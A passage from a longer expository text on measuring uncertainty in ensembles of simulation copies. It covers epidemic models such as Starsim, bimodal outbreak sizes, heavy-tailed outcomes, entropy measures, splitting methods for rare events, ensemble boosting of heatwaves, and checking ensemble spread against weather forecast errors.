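After collecting the forecasts, Lee and colleagues changed what their copies had in common. They had used the epidemic software Starsim to simulate four regions of 5,000 people, which differed only in how contagious the disease was. For each region, they ran the simulation with 300 random seeds and wrote a report on the run whose total infections by day 20 were closest to the median. For the least contagious disease, the report gave total infections of 32, 66, 118, 225 and 431 on days 0, 5, 10, 15 and 20, with 327 people infectious on day 20. It also gave the rates of contact, infection and recovery. Forecasters had to predict how many more people would catch the disease by day 40 or day 60.

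To find the true distribution of the answer, they first pooled all runs whose total on day 20 was within 15 per cent of the total in the reported run. This left 131 of the 300 runs for the least contagious disease and 290 for the most contagious. The runs in a pool can be in quite different situations. With the least contagious disease, the total was growing by about 14 per cent a day, so the pool could mix epidemics a day ahead of the reported one with others a day behind. With the most contagious disease, 3,994 people had caught it by day 20 in the reported run, which left 1,006 to infect, but a run at the lower edge of the 15 per cent window had 1,605 left and a run at the upper edge had 407. The pooling also ignored the number of infectious people and the earlier totals, although the forecasters saw both.

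Lee and colleagues later replaced the pools for every question that had a numerical answer. They saved the complete state of each reported run at the end of day 20 and drew 1,000 new sets of seeds for it. They ran each set four times, with 0, 25, 50 and 90 per cent of people vaccinated, for a total of 16,000 copies. They kept the original forecasts, so the scores changed only because the pools did.

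For the yes-or-no questions, which asked whether one region would have more infections than another, Lee and colleagues kept the pools and compared every run in one region's pool with every run in the other's. In one case this gave 20,567 comparisons, but they came from only 288 runs, so they are far from independent. The main results exclude these questions.

A pool shows what happens after outbreaks of roughly this size on day 20, while the copies show what can still happen in one particular outbreak. The distribution given the report differs from both. The pool will usually be too wide, because the report contains six exact numbers about the epidemic's course and the pool is matched only to within 15 per cent of one of them. The copies all start with the same people infected, the same network and the same recovery dates. A reader of the report doesn't know these details, so the copies'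 spread will usually be too narrow. The copies may also centre on the wrong value if the infectious people in this run happen to have unusually many contacts.

Lee and colleagues acknowledge this and note that finding the distribution given the report would require a distribution over the states compatible with it. Their 300 runs were not enough to estimate one, because in each region only the reported run matched its own report exactly. If each of the six numbers had a 1 in 30 chance of matching, given the ones before it, it would take about 729 million runs on average to get one match. One could instead accept approximate matches on all six numbers, or use a method like that of Bindi and colleagues.

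The information missing from the report may not matter much for the middle of the distribution. When Lee and colleagues put the report's numbers into the standard epidemic equations, the result differed from the copies' median by 2 to 12 per cent for every question without vaccination. Part of that difference comes from the equations' simplification of the simulation rather than from the missing information. In a region where almost all copies end alike, even a few per cent of the median can be more than the spread.

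### The border between state and chance

A modeller who saves the "complete state" still has a choice. The state excludes random numbers that the program has not yet drawn, and which ones it has drawn by a given moment depends on how the program was written.

Suppose the program for the walk draws its coin flips in blocks of 25 to save time. When the researcher saves it after step 60, the flips up to step 75 are already in memory, and every copy uses them. Only the last 25 steps can differ between copies, so the spread is 5 instead of 6.3. The spread is 5 whenever she saves between steps 51 and 75. The table lists the results for four choices of what the runs share after step 60.

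| What the runs share | Standard deviation of the end point |
|---|---|
| The number of steps made | 10 |
| Also the walker's position | 6.3 |
| Also the flips up to step 75 | 5 |
| Also the state of the random number generator | 0 |

The last row shows the mistake of loading a snapshot without reseeding. The zero is correct for someone who knows the generator's state and can compute every future flip, which is not the uncertainty people want to measure.

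In Starsim, it is easier than in most programs to make identical copies by mistake. As Klein and colleagues describe, the software keeps a separate sequence of random numbers for each kind of decision. At every time step it resets each sequence to its starting point and then jumps ahead by an amount that depends on the step, so the numbers for day 25 depend only on the seed and the day. If a researcher tries to make the copies differ by drawing a few extra numbers after loading the saved state, the next reset cancels the change and the copies remain identical. She has to replace the seed from which all the sequences start.

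#### Recovery dates

The copies also share the recovery dates that Starsim draws in advance, and a rough calculation gives an idea of how much these dates matter. In the least contagious region, 327 people are infectious on day 20. Each has about six contacts a day and a 0.03 probability of infecting each contact, which gives 0.18 infections a day. If the remaining lengths of their illnesses are exponentially distributed with a mean of 10 days, and they never run out of people to infect, then on average each infects 1.8 others, for a total of 589.

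If the copies share the recovery dates, the number of people each person infects has an average variance of 1.8, and the total for all 327 has a standard deviation of about 24. If each copy draws new dates, the uncertain length of the illness adds $0.18^2 \times 10^2 = 3.24$ to each person's variance, and the standard deviation of the total rises to about 41. Nearly two thirds of this larger variance comes from the recovery dates, which one program treats as chance and the other as part of the state.

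Holme and Takaguchi's program determines each recovery only when it happens, so it treats all future recoveries as random. The two programs simulate nearly the same textbook disease, but the spreads in their results are not comparable.

If the dates are redrawn in every copy, as suggested earlier, each new date must account for the days already spent ill, because the chance of recovering in Starsim depends on them. Redrawing would be simpler in Holme and Takaguchi's model, where that chance is the same however long a person has been ill. In Starsim, one way is to draw complete illness lengths until one is longer than the time since infection. Giving everybody a full new illness length from the saved state would keep people infectious too long.

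#### Future contacts

Runs of a simulation can also share future events. Holme simulated diseases on records of real encounters, from a conference and a gallery among other places. In one version the disease could spread only when and where the record showed a contact, so all runs shared the same future meetings, as if the forecaster knew them in advance. In other versions he discarded the times, or assumed that anyone could meet anyone. When the only infection the runs shared was the first, outcomes were usually most predictable in the version with dated contacts. Much uncertainty remained, however. A fifth of the way through the recording period, the diversity of outbreak sizes had rarely dropped below a fifth of its initial value.

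If all copies of a simulation read the same input file, their spread leaves out any uncertainty about the data in that file. For example, if all copies of a simulated mosquito-borne epidemic read the same daily temperatures, their spread shows how uncertain the forecast would be if next month's weather were already known. To include uncertainty about the weather, the modeller would have to give each copy a different plausible temperature file.

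### Is the spread irreducible?

Researchers often call the uncertainty measured with copies irreducible, meaning that no further study could remove it. Penn and colleagues use the usual terms, *aleatoric* for uncertainty due to randomness and *epistemic* for uncertainty due to imperfect knowledge. One of their examples makes this division look less firm than it sounds.

One study simulated the British COVID-19 epidemic from 31 January 2020, using parameters that scientists largely knew by 16 March and assuming that nobody had a reliable count of deaths. Allowing for chance, the epidemic could have caused more than four times as many deaths as actually occurred. The study then assumed that all transmission stopped on 17 March, so that only people already infected could still die. Even then, the range due to chance reached 2.5 times the actual number of deaths.

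Penn and colleagues count all of this uncertainty as aleatoric, which is correct for a forecast made in January. But in the scenario without further transmission, every infection had already happened by 17 March. For a forecaster on that day, uncertainty about the number of infected people came from missing knowledge, much of which widespread testing could have supplied. A snapshot saved that day would contain the infections, so its copies would differ only in who died and when.

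The limit on $R^2$ from the previous section applies only to forecasters whose information lies within the state as the modeller has defined it. A forecaster with other information can do better. In the walk, somebody who has seen the flips up to step 75 will typically miss by 5 instead of 6.3. In an epidemic, a doctor who can tell from a patient's symptoms how long the illness will last knows something that is random in Holme and Takaguchi's model.

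The size of the spread therefore also depends on the model's level of detail. When an epidemic model draws a random number to decide whether one person infects another, that number stands in for everything the model leaves out, such as how close the two people stood and whether a window was open. A more detailed model could include some of these things in the state. Its copies would then have a smaller spread, even though the disease was the same. For practical purposes, I think it's right that nobody will ever measure the distance between every two people in a city, but this is a judgement about what forecasters can find out, and running more copies can't test it.

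*On the predictability of infectious disease outbreaks* (2017) measures predictability without any model of transmission, using past outbreaks of nine diseases, from measles to gonorrhoea. Its measure, permutation entropy, is based on the order of neighbouring values in a series, for example whether three successive counts rise, fall or peak in the middle. If all orders are about equally common, the series is hard to predict. The study finds a barrier to forecasting from such series, but leaves open whether barriers to outbreak forecasting come from poor data and gaps in understanding or from the nature of the system. Martin and colleagues met the same difficulty with posts on Twitter, where even small errors in estimating a post's quality lowered the best possible $R^2$, and nobody knows how far better data could reduce those errors.

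A modeller can avoid most of this ambiguity by publishing, next to the spread, a list of what the copies shared and who could have known each item at the time of the snapshot. For Starsim, the list would include the totals, which any reader of the report knows; the contact network, which a very thorough survey might reveal; and the recovery dates, which exist only inside the program.

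## Checking the shape of the outcomes

Readers tend to take "500 plus or minus 100" to mean a bell curve, with about two thirds of the copies within 100 of the mean. The end points of the walk follow roughly this shape, but many other outcomes don't, and for those a correct standard deviation can still mislead readers about what may happen. A histogram of the copies usually shows the problem.

### Outbreaks that take off or die out

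Suppose one infectious person arrives in a town of 10,000 people, none of them immune. Each early case infects two others on average, and the exact number follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of independent chance events. With probability $e^{-2}$, about 0.14, the first case infects nobody and the outbreak is over. It can also die out a little later. Write $q$ for the probability that a chain of infections started by one case dies out. If the first case infects $k$ people, all $k$ of their chains have to die out, which has probability $q^k$. Averaging over the Poisson distribution gives

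$$q = e^{-2(1-q)},$$

and the solution is 0.20.

Outbreaks that survive this early phase grow until the disease runs short of people to infect. If a share $r$ of the town eventually catches it, each person has $2r$ infectious contacts on average and avoids infection with probability $e^{-2r}$, so $1-r = e^{-2r}$. The positive solution is $r = 0.797$, or about 7,970 people. This is the equation for $q$ with $r$ in place of $1-q$, so in this model the probability of a major outbreak equals the share of people it infects, as *Basic stochastic transmission models and their inference* (Britton, 2018) points out.

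Over many copies, the mean outbreak size is $0.797 \times 7{,}970$, about 6,350, and the standard deviation is $7{,}970\sqrt{0.797 \times 0.203}$, about 3,200. Both numbers are correct, but almost no copy ends near 6,350. Outbreaks that die out infect fewer than two people on average, counting the first case. The large outbreaks have a standard deviation of only about 70, so nearly all end between 7,750 and 8,200. A range of two overall standard deviations on either side of the overall mean would run from below zero to 12,750, which is more people than live in the town.

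In *Numerical Integration of the Master Equation in Some Models of Stochastic Epidemiology*, Jenkinson and Goutsias (2012) found the same problem in a model of a 1978 influenza epidemic that started with one sick pupil at an English boarding school. They calculated the exact probability of every combination of susceptible and infected pupils. The usual band around the mean again ran below zero and above the number of pupils, and they call the mean and standard deviation "not appropriate" for this model. An earlier study had assumed a bell curve, which made its means too high and its standard deviations too low.

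If 20 infectious people arrive in the town instead of one, all 20 chains of infection have to die out for the outbreak to stay small, which has a probability of about $10^{-14}$. Only the large outbreaks remain, and the standard deviation falls from 3,200 to about 70. A researcher studying the same disease in the same town would therefore find the epidemic very uncertain after saving the simulation at the first case, but almost predictable after saving it with 20 people infectious. Even a second case makes a large difference. In *How many outbreaks before an epidemic?*, Rapallo, Scalas and Terna (2025) simulated this model with 512 susceptible people and found that the outbreak stayed small in 20 per cent of runs that started from one case and 4 per cent of runs that started from two.

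The average number of infections per case doesn't alone determine the probability that an outbreak dies out. In the town, every case is infectious for the same length of time. If that time instead varies from person to person according to an exponential distribution, Britton's formula gives a probability of $1/2$ instead of 0.20, because many people recover before they infect anyone. Large outbreaks still reach 7,970 people, but the mean falls to about 3,980 and the standard deviation rises to about the same number.

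The clusters are not always so distinct. When each case infected only 1.1 others on average, Rapallo and colleagues found no second peak. In a population of 10,000, the median outbreak had two cases, but a tenth of outbreaks had about 1,700 or more. They also used a detailed model of COVID-19 in Piedmont, Italy, scaled down to 4,350 people. They ran it 5,000 times with public health measures and 5,000 times without. The runs formed two clear clusters without the measures, but with them the clusters partly merged and outbreaks of every size up to about 1,800 occurred.

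#### Noticing the clusters

A histogram shows the two clusters clearly if there are enough copies. With ten copies started from the first case in the town, there is a 10 per cent chance that all of them become large outbreaks, leaving no sign in the data that the disease can die out.

Some numerical checks don't reveal that the outcomes are far from a normal distribution. The kurtosis, which is used to detect extreme values, is 3.2 for the town's epidemic, almost the same as the normal distribution's 3. Counting the copies close to the mean is a better check. In a normal distribution, about 20 per cent of copies lie within a quarter of a standard deviation of the mean, but in the epidemic practically none do.

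Quantiles help if the researcher picks enough of them. In the town, the 25th percentile is about 7,860 infections and the 75th is about 8,000, so someone who reports only these two will think the epidemic is almost certain to be large. The 10th percentile is a single case and the 90th is about 8,050. Adding these shows that the outbreak can also stay small, but it doesn't show that there are no outcomes in between.

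Once the researcher has seen two clusters, she can describe them separately. Rapallo and colleagues smooth the histogram, find the lowest point between the two peaks and count the runs on each side. For the town, this would give a 20 per cent chance of a handful of cases and an 80 per cent chance of about 7,970, give or take 70. By the law of total variance, more than 99.9 per cent of the variance comes from whether the outbreak takes off, so better information about anything else would hardly improve the forecast.

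Many published graphs of epidemic curves show the median and a band of percentiles, calculated separately for each day. But copies peak on different days, so on any one day most of them are below their own peaks. If each of five copies has 100 people in hospital for one week and none at any other time, and the five weeks don't overlap, the median is zero every day. *Fixed-time descriptive statistics underestimate extremes of epidemic curve ensembles* (2020) recommends ranking entire curves instead, or estimating the probability of a specific scenario. For a hospital with 80 beds, the useful number is the share of copies that ever exceed 80 patients.

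### Rare events

For a yes-or-no outcome, coded as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{q(1-q)}$, where $q$ is now the probability of the event. A coin toss has a standard deviation of 0.50, the largest possible. A dam has a standard deviation of 0.10 whether its probability of failure is 0.01 or 0.99. The small spread means that a forecaster can be nearly sure of the outcome, but it isn't a reason to ignore the remaining 1 per cent. Reporting the probability itself makes clear how likely failure is.

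Measuring the outcome in money accounts for the consequences, but different risks can still have the same standard deviation. If a dam has a 1% chance of a failure that would cost €1 billion, the loss has a standard deviation of about €100 million. A coin toss between losing nothing and losing €200 million also has a standard deviation of €100 million. The average loss is €10 million for the dam and €100 million for the coin toss, but the worst case is five times as bad for the dam. The standard deviation doesn't distinguish these two risks, although an insurer and a government might rank them differently.

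### Heavy tails

Some outcomes have no finite standard deviation. The *Pareto distribution*, often used for wealth and the sizes of cities, has a tail that shrinks as a power of the outcome. With an exponent of 1.5 and a minimum of 1,

$$P(Y > y) = y^{-1.5}.$$

The mean outcome $y$ is 3, but the variance is infinite. Outcomes up to a limit $M$ contribute $3(\sqrt{M}-1)$ to the average of $y^2$, and this contribution grows without bound as $M$ rises.

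Any actual ensemble still gives a finite standard deviation. The largest outcome among $N$ copies is typically around $N^{2/3}$, which is 100 for 1,000 copies and 10,000 for a million. Larger ensembles include more extreme values, so the estimated standard deviation typically grows in proportion to $N^{1/6}$ when $N$ is large. Running 64 times as many copies therefore typically doubles it. Two researchers who run 1,000 and 64,000 copies of the same snapshot will publish different spreads even if neither makes a mistake.

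One way to detect this is to calculate what share of the sum of squared deviations comes from the most extreme copy. The share is about 1 per cent for 1,000 normally distributed copies, but for this Pareto distribution it is at least a quarter on average, however large the ensemble. Another way is to compare the spread of the first tenth of the copies with the spread of all of them, ideally for several ensembles.

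The true variance in a simulation is usually finite because every simulated population has a limit. For example, a post can't reach more users than the network has. But if the limit is millions and most posts reach three people, the variance estimate can keep growing through as many copies as it is practical to run. Quantiles are much more stable. For the Pareto example, the median is 1.6, the 90th percentile is 4.6 and the 99th is 21.5, and running more copies only makes the estimates of these values more precise.

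### Growth, limits and categories

Quantities that grow or shrink by a percentage at each step also develop long tails, but taking logarithms removes them. Suppose an economy starts at 100 and is multiplied or divided by 1.1 at each step, depending on a coin flip. After 40 steps the median is still 100, the mean is 120 and the standard deviation is 79, so two standard deviations below the mean is −38, a value the economy can never reach. The logarithm moves up or down by 0.095 at each step, like the walk, and its standard deviation is $0.095 \times 6.3 = 0.60$. This corresponds to a factor of $e^{0.60}$, about 1.8, and roughly seven copies in ten lie between 55 and 183.

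Over longer horizons the mean becomes unrepresentative too. After 400 steps the mean is about 613 and only one copy in six ends above it, while the median is still 100. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the researcher has to count copies that end at zero separately, such as those in which an epidemic dies out.

Outcomes close to a limit cause the opposite difficulty, because they have little room to vary. If an outbreak infects 98 per cent of a town on average with a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, one standard deviation above the mean is 101 per cent. The small spread also doesn't show that the influences on the outcome have stopped varying. A common remedy is to use the *log-odds*, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$ for a share $p$, which has no upper or lower limit. Raising the log-odds by 0.5 moves a share of 50 per cent to 62 per cent, but a share of 98 per cent only to 98.8 per cent.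 On this scale, researchers can compare the uncertainty in close and one-sided elections.

Unordered categories have no meaningful standard deviation. Suppose a strategy game has five civilizations, numbered 1 to 5, and the outcome is the winner. If civilization 1 wins in half of the copies and civilization 5 wins in the other half, the standard deviation of the winner's number is 2. If the winners are instead civilizations 2 and 3, again split evenly, it is 0.5. The uncertainty is the same in both cases, and the standard deviations differ only because of the numbering.

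### Other measures of uncertainty

*Entropy* works for categories because it uses only their probabilities:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i,$$

where $p_i$ is the share of copies in category $i$. It is zero if all copies agree and largest if all categories are equally common. Two equally likely winners give 0.69 whichever numbers they have, five give 1.61, and the dam that fails with probability 0.01 gives 0.06. Entropy ignores distances, so an outbreak that infects either 1 or 2 people with equal probability has the same entropy as one that infects either 1 or 8,000. For numerical outcomes it also depends on how the researcher divides the range into bins, since halving the width of narrow bins adds about 0.69.

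The table compares the measures for the town's epidemic. The entropy there is for two categories, whether the outbreak takes off or dies out.

| Measure | Question it answers | Value | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard deviation | How large is the typical error of forecasting the mean? | 3,200 | Extreme copies dominate it |
| 25th to 75th percentile | Where does the middle half of the copies lie? | 7,860 to 8,000 | Leaves out half of the copies |
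| 10th to 90th percentile | Where do the middle 80 per cent lie? | 1 to 8,050 | Can't show a gap in the middle |
| Mean absolute difference | How far apart do two copies end on average? | 2,600 | Doesn't separate what the state explains |
| Entropy | How evenly do the copies divide among the categories? | 0.50 | Ignores distances |

Quantile ranges also need more copies than the standard deviation. For a normal outcome, reaching the same precision takes about 1.6 times as many copies for the 10th-to-90th percentile range and 2.7 times as many for the 25th-to-75th range. The mean absolute difference needs hardly any extra copies and stays finite for the Pareto example, where it is 3.

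#### Relative entropy

All these measures describe only the copies. Tippett and DelSole explain in *What is predictability?* that climate scientists instead ask whether a forecast differs from one based on long-term averages. Rain fell on a third of past 4th of July holidays in Nyack, New York, and a forecaster in April can do no better than a 33 per cent chance for this year. A climate scientist would therefore call the rain unpredictable, even though 33 per cent is a good forecast. To illustrate the comparison, Tippett and DelSole use two sets of 11 temperature forecasts for a place in Texas, one starting on 1 April 1999 and the other on 1 April 2019. The sets are clearly different for about a week, then become almost indistinguishable in the second week because the starting conditions no longer matter.

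*Relative entropy* measures this difference. If $u_i$ is the unconditional probability of category $i$, before anyone knows the state, then

$$R = \sum_i p_i \ln \frac{p_i}{u_i}.$$

It is zero when the copies have the same distribution as the unconditional runs, and grows as the two distributions move apart. In the earlier example of a disease that gets a foothold in a town with probability 0.1, the unconditional probability of 1,000 infections is 0.05. A snapshot with a foothold raises it to 0.5, so

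$$R = 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.05} + 0.5 \ln\frac{0.5}{0.95} = 0.83.$$

A snapshot without a foothold lowers the probability to zero and has a relative entropy of only 0.05. The standard deviation ranks the two snapshots' predictability in the opposite order, since it is 500 for the town with a foothold and 0 for the one without. Learning that the town has a foothold changes the forecast a great deal but leaves the outcome very uncertain.

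For normal outcomes with spread $s$, unconditional spread $\sigma_u$ and a distance $d$ between the copies' mean and the unconditional mean, the formula becomes

$$R = \frac{1}{2}\left(\ln\frac{\sigma_u^2}{s^2} + \frac{s^2}{\sigma_u^2} - 1\right) + \frac{d^2}{2\sigma_u^2}.$$

The part in brackets depends on the spread, and the last term on how unusual the expected outcome is. After step 60 of the walk, the spread is 6.3 at every position, but the relative entropy is 0.16 at position 0 and 1.44 at position 16. Kleeman (2011), in *Information Theory and Dynamical System Predictability*, reviews calculations for weather and climate and concludes that the distance from the normal state may be more important than the spread in some applications. Forecasts may therefore be most useful when the present state is far from normal, even if they are no more certain than usual.

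The relative entropy averaged over all snapshots is the *mutual information* between the state and the outcome. For the walk it is $\frac{1}{2}\ln(100/40) = 0.46$. Catt (2026), in *Forecastability as an Information-Theoretic Limit on Prediction*, uses it as a limit on how much any method can improve on the unconditional forecast, measured by the logarithmic score, and credits the result to DelSole. For normal outcomes the mutual information equals $-\frac{1}{2}\ln(1-R^2)$, where $R^2$ is the best possible share of explained variance, so the walk's 0.46 corresponds to its limit of 0.6. This formula may not hold for other outcomes. Relative entropy, unlike $R^2$, has no upper limit, so *Quantifying the Predictability of ENSO Complexity* (2022), a study of El Niño, rescales it.

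The main drawback of relative entropy is the amount of data it needs. The researcher needs the unconditional distribution as well as the copies, and if a copy lands in a category that no unconditional run reached, the estimate is infinite. Small ensembles also give estimates that are too high. With 50 copies in 20 categories, the excess is about 0.19 on average, more than the true value for a walker at position 0. Relative entropy also depends on the perfect-model assumption. In *Measuring the potential utility of seasonal climate predictions*, Tippett, Kleeman and Tang calculated it from a climate model's ensemble to find out how much sea temperatures affect seasonal rainfall in three regions. Errors in the model could make real forecasts less useful than their values suggest.

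### Copying in stages

None of these measures helps if the event that matters doesn't occur in any copy. An event with a probability of 1 in 10,000 often doesn't occur even in 10,000 copies. Restarting the runs that come closest to the event, as mentioned earlier, takes less computation. The basic version of this method, called *splitting*, has five steps.

1. Choose a number that measures how close a state is to the event, and a series of rising levels for it. Reaching the last level is the event itself.
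2. Start $N$ copies from the snapshot. Save the state of each copy when it first reaches the lowest level, and drop copies that reach the horizon without doing so.
3. Record the share of copies that reached the level.
4. Draw $N$ starting points at random from the saved states, allowing repeats, and continue each with a new seed towards the next level.
5. Repeat until the last level, then multiply the shares.

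*Rare Event Simulation for non-Markovian repairable Fault Trees* (2019) gives an example with five copies per stage. Two of five copies reach one level, three of five reach the next, and two of five reach the event, so the estimated probability of the event is $\frac{2}{5} \times \frac{3}{5} \times \frac{2}{5} = 0.096$.

The probability that a walk of 100 steps ever reaches +39 is about 1 in 13,000. Setting levels at 17, 26, 33 and 39 divides the climb into four stages, each with a probability of about 0.1. The saved states must include the step count, because a walker who reaches 17 at step 41 has 59 steps left to climb further, while one who reaches it at step 95 has only five.

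#### The gain in precision

Suppose an event has a probability of exactly 1 in 10,000, made up of four stages of 0.1, and the researcher runs 1,000 copies in each. The relative variance of the share at one stage is

$$\frac{1-0.1}{0.1 \times 1{,}000} = 0.009.$$

The relative variances of independent factors approximately add, so the product has a relative variance of 0.036 and a relative error of about 19 per cent. With 10,000 direct copies the relative error is about 100 per cent, and reducing it to 19 per cent would take about 278,000 copies. The staged copies are also shorter on average, because most start partway through.

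The number of stages matters less once there are several. When the same 4,000 copies are divided between the stages, the error is 31 per cent with two stages, 18 per cent with six and 19 per cent with eight. The method is most efficient when every stage has the same probability, but the researcher doesn't know the probabilities in advance. *Rare Event Simulation and Splitting for Discontinuous Random Variables* (2015) describes adaptive versions, in which the program sets the levels as it runs, for example at the value that the best tenth of the copies reached.

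The ideal error of 19 per cent assumes that all states saved at one level have the same chance of reaching the next. In the walk, their chances differ because some walkers have more steps left. If most of the later copies descend from a few ancestors, they resemble one another and the real error is larger. Ranking states by their probability of leading to the event would be best, but researchers run the simulation because they don't know those probabilities. They can measure the actual error by running the procedure several times and comparing the results.

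A program can split each successful run into a set number of new ones instead of keeping the number of copies fixed. *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities* (2016) describes the difficulty of choosing this number. If each run has a 0.1 probability of succeeding at each stage, ten new runs per success keep the total steady. Five new runs would halve the total at every stage, making the estimate noisy, and twenty would double it, making the work grow exponentially.

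*RESTART* is a variant that starts with a single run. The program splits a run whenever it rises past a level, and ends any new run that falls back below the level where it began. Only the original run continues below that level, so the program spends little time on runs that move away from the event. The program weights each occurrence of the event to correct for the splitting. If the run has passed three levels and split into ten at each, the weight is 1/1,000.

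Without correct weights, choosing which runs to continue distorts the results. Gilmer and Sullivan (2001), in *Study of an Ergodicity Pitfall in Multitrajectory Simulation*, simulated small battles in which random events could split a run into several branches, each with its own probability. The number of branches soon grew too large, so their program gave priority to splitting the more probable ones and chose a single random continuation for the others. In the smallest battle, adding runs beyond about 10,000 did not bring the distribution of outcomes closer to a reference distribution from 50 million ordinary simulations. Some outcomes were reached through branches that were far less probable on average, so the program under-represented them. Gilmer and Sullivan warn military planners against pruning unlikely possibilities to save computing time.

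### Extreme heat

Climate scientists use staged copying because the heatwaves that worry them most are too rare to study with ordinary simulations. In 2018, Ragone and colleagues adapted a cloning method that compares the simulations at regular intervals, copies those heading for extreme heat and drops others, while tracking the weights needed to estimate probabilities. The method suits heat that lasts for weeks because the copies need time to diverge between selections. In a short heatwave, the peak is over before copies made during it can become much hotter.

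*Ensemble boosting*, which Gessner and colleagues introduced in 2021, solves this by starting the copies earlier. A researcher finds the worst heatwaves in an existing simulation, goes back to the saved state some days before each peak, and continues it many times with tiny changes. Climate models are usually deterministic, so these changes make the copies diverge, as different random seeds would in other simulations. Bloin-Wibe, Noyelle and colleagues alter the humidity by at most about one part in 10 trillion in *Estimating return periods for extreme events in climate models through Ensemble Boosting* (2025). Copies that start too late all repeat the original heatwave, while most of those that start too early have ordinary weather by the time of the original peak.

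*Storylines for unprecedented heatwaves based on ensemble boosting* (Fischer, Beyerle and colleagues, 2023) tests the method on the June 2021 heatwave in the Pacific Northwest of North America, when the temperature in Lytton, Canada, reached 49.6 °C. Averaged over the region, the daily maximum temperature broke the previous record by almost 5 °C. Standard statistical estimates that used earlier records and ignored the warming trend implied that such an event could never happen.

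In 930 simulated years, Fischer and colleagues found no heatwave as extreme as the real one relative to the model's usual year-to-year variation. For five of the worst simulated heatwaves, they then started at least 100 copies on each of a range of days. By the same measure, the hottest copy exceeded the real event in four of the five cases. Starting about 12 days before the peak worked best for one heatwave they examined closely. For two of the heatwaves, raising the number of copies from 100 to 500 added only 0.1 °C to the maximum. Copying the hottest copies again a day later added another 0.2 °C, which suggests that adding stages can raise the maximum more than adding copies.

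The same method produced heatwaves 2 to 3 °C above the record around Paris and 6 to 7 °C above it around Chicago. Fischer and colleagues urge great caution about these numbers because they come from one model. Such simulations are *storylines*, physically plausible events with no probability attached. *The 2023 North Atlantic marine heatwave* applies boosting to ocean temperatures and concludes that the event could have become far more extreme.

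#### From storylines to probabilities

The share of boosted copies that exceed a temperature isn't its probability, since the researcher started them all from conditions that had already led to a heatwave. Bloin-Wibe and colleagues recover the probability by combining it with that of the original heatwaves. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original simulation exceeds a threshold once in 20 years. Of the copies started before these events, 40 per cent exceed the threshold again and 2 per cent exceed a much higher temperature. One in 20 of the copies that pass the threshold therefore reaches the higher temperature, and its yearly probability is

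$$\frac{1}{20} \times \frac{0.02}{0.40} = \frac{1}{400}.$$

This is splitting with one extra stage. According to Bloin-Wibe and colleagues, a key assumption is that the few heatwaves chosen for copying represent all the conditions that could lead to a heatwave. If a different weather pattern could produce even greater heat but did not occur in the original simulation, the copies would not include it, however many were run.

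In a test against a 4,000-year simulation of the climate before industrialisation, boosting gave matching results with about a sixth of the computing. Under present-day conditions, the 2021 heatwave is estimated to be a once-in-2,500-years event in the model, with a range of 2,000 to 4,000 years.

Researchers are now combining these methods with machine learning. *A hybrid machine learning-analog framework for downscaling unprecedented climate extremes* (2026) adds local detail to coarse climate simulations. It uses 3,600 boosted heatwaves around Paris, with 100 copies from each of 12 starting days for each of three original events. *AI-boosted rare event sampling to characterize extreme weather* (2025) combines staged copying with an AI emulator, a fast model trained to imitate a climate model, to estimate how often week-long heatwaves hit France and the American Midwest.

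Emulators also need less computation, which makes it easier to skip the stages and run a very large number of ordinary simulations. *Quantifying Very Extreme Precipitation and Temperature Using Huge Ensembles* (2025) does this for heat and rain with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 100,000. With an ensemble of 10,560 members, the relative uncertainty of its temperature estimates is below 5 per cent in almost all cases. That figure covers only sampling error. The estimates also depend on whether the emulator gets the extremes right, and it was trained on a climate in which such heat is very rare.

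## Checking the spread against real forecast errors

Copies of a simulation describe the real world only if the real world behaves like one more copy. This perfect-model assumption holds if the model turns each starting state into the right distribution of outcomes, and if the spread of the copies' starting states matches forecasters' uncertainty about the present. A single forecast is a weak test of this assumption. If one party wins an election in 30 per cent of the copies and then wins the real election, the simulation may be right or wrong. Over hundreds of forecasts, a faulty simulation produces a pattern in the errors. Weather forecasters are best placed to look for such patterns because they make forecasts every day and learn within two weeks how each one turned out.

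The idea of forecasting a distribution of weather dates from 1969, when the meteorologist Edward Epstein proposed equations for the mean and variance of the future atmosphere. Solving them for a realistic weather model took far too much computation. In 1974 Cecil Leith showed that a modest number of ordinary model runs could replace the equations if the starting states were a representative sample of the atmosphere's possible true states. The British Met Office began running a small ensemble in November 1985, according to Palmer (2018) in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*. Its monthly outlook combined seven runs started from successive estimates of the weather, 12 hours apart. According to *Twenty-five years of ensemble prediction at ECMWF*, the European centre completed its first operational ensemble on 24 November 1992, with 33 members and a grid of about 200 kilometres. The centre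 ran it three times a week at first. The American weather service also started an ensemble in 1992.

### The error that a spread implies

Suppose the assumption holds. On a given day, the real outcome $y$ and the $n$ copies $x_1, \dots, x_n$ are then independent draws from one distribution with mean $m$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The forecast is the copies' average $\bar{x}$, and its error is

$$y - \bar{x} = (y - m) - (\bar{x} - m).$$

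The first bracket has variance $\sigma^2$ because $y$ is a single draw. The second has variance $\sigma^2/n$ because it is the error of an average of $n$ draws. Both average zero and they are independent, so the variances add:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y-\bar{x})^2\big] = \sigma^2 + \frac{\sigma^2}{n} = \frac{n+1}{n}\,\sigma^2.$$

The true variance $\sigma^2$ is unknown and changes from day to day, but the ensemble variance $s^2$, computed with $n-1$ in the denominator, equals it on average. Over many forecasts, the mean squared error of the ensemble mean should therefore equal $(n+1)/n$ times the average ensemble variance. Leutbecher and Palmer (2007) derive this condition in *Ensemble Forecasting*, a review of the methods used at ECMWF.

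With ten copies the factor is 1.1. The walk after step 60 has a variance of 40, so ten-copy forecasts of its end point should have a mean squared error of 44 and a typical error of 6.6. In the earlier example of a fair simulated coin and a biased real one, the mean squared error is 106.4. This is the sum of 64 from the copies' mean being 8 too low on average, 38.4 from the variance of the real walk, and 4 from the variance of the ten-copy average. The check would therefore reveal the mismatch between the coins after a modest number of walks.

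With $n=1$ the factor is 2, so a single run of a perfect model has twice the mean squared error of an average of very many runs. With $n=8$ the factor is 1.125, which explains why Leith thought that about eight runs were enough for a good average.

Small mistakes in the calculation can make a sound ensemble look faulty. If a researcher computes the variance of ten copies by dividing by $n$ instead of $n-1$, she gets 36 for the walk instead of 40. If she then compares 36 with the squared error of 44 without any correction, the spread, measured as a standard deviation, seems about 10 per cent too small. Multiplying a variance computed this way by $(n+1)/(n-1)$, which is 11/9 here, corrects the comparison.

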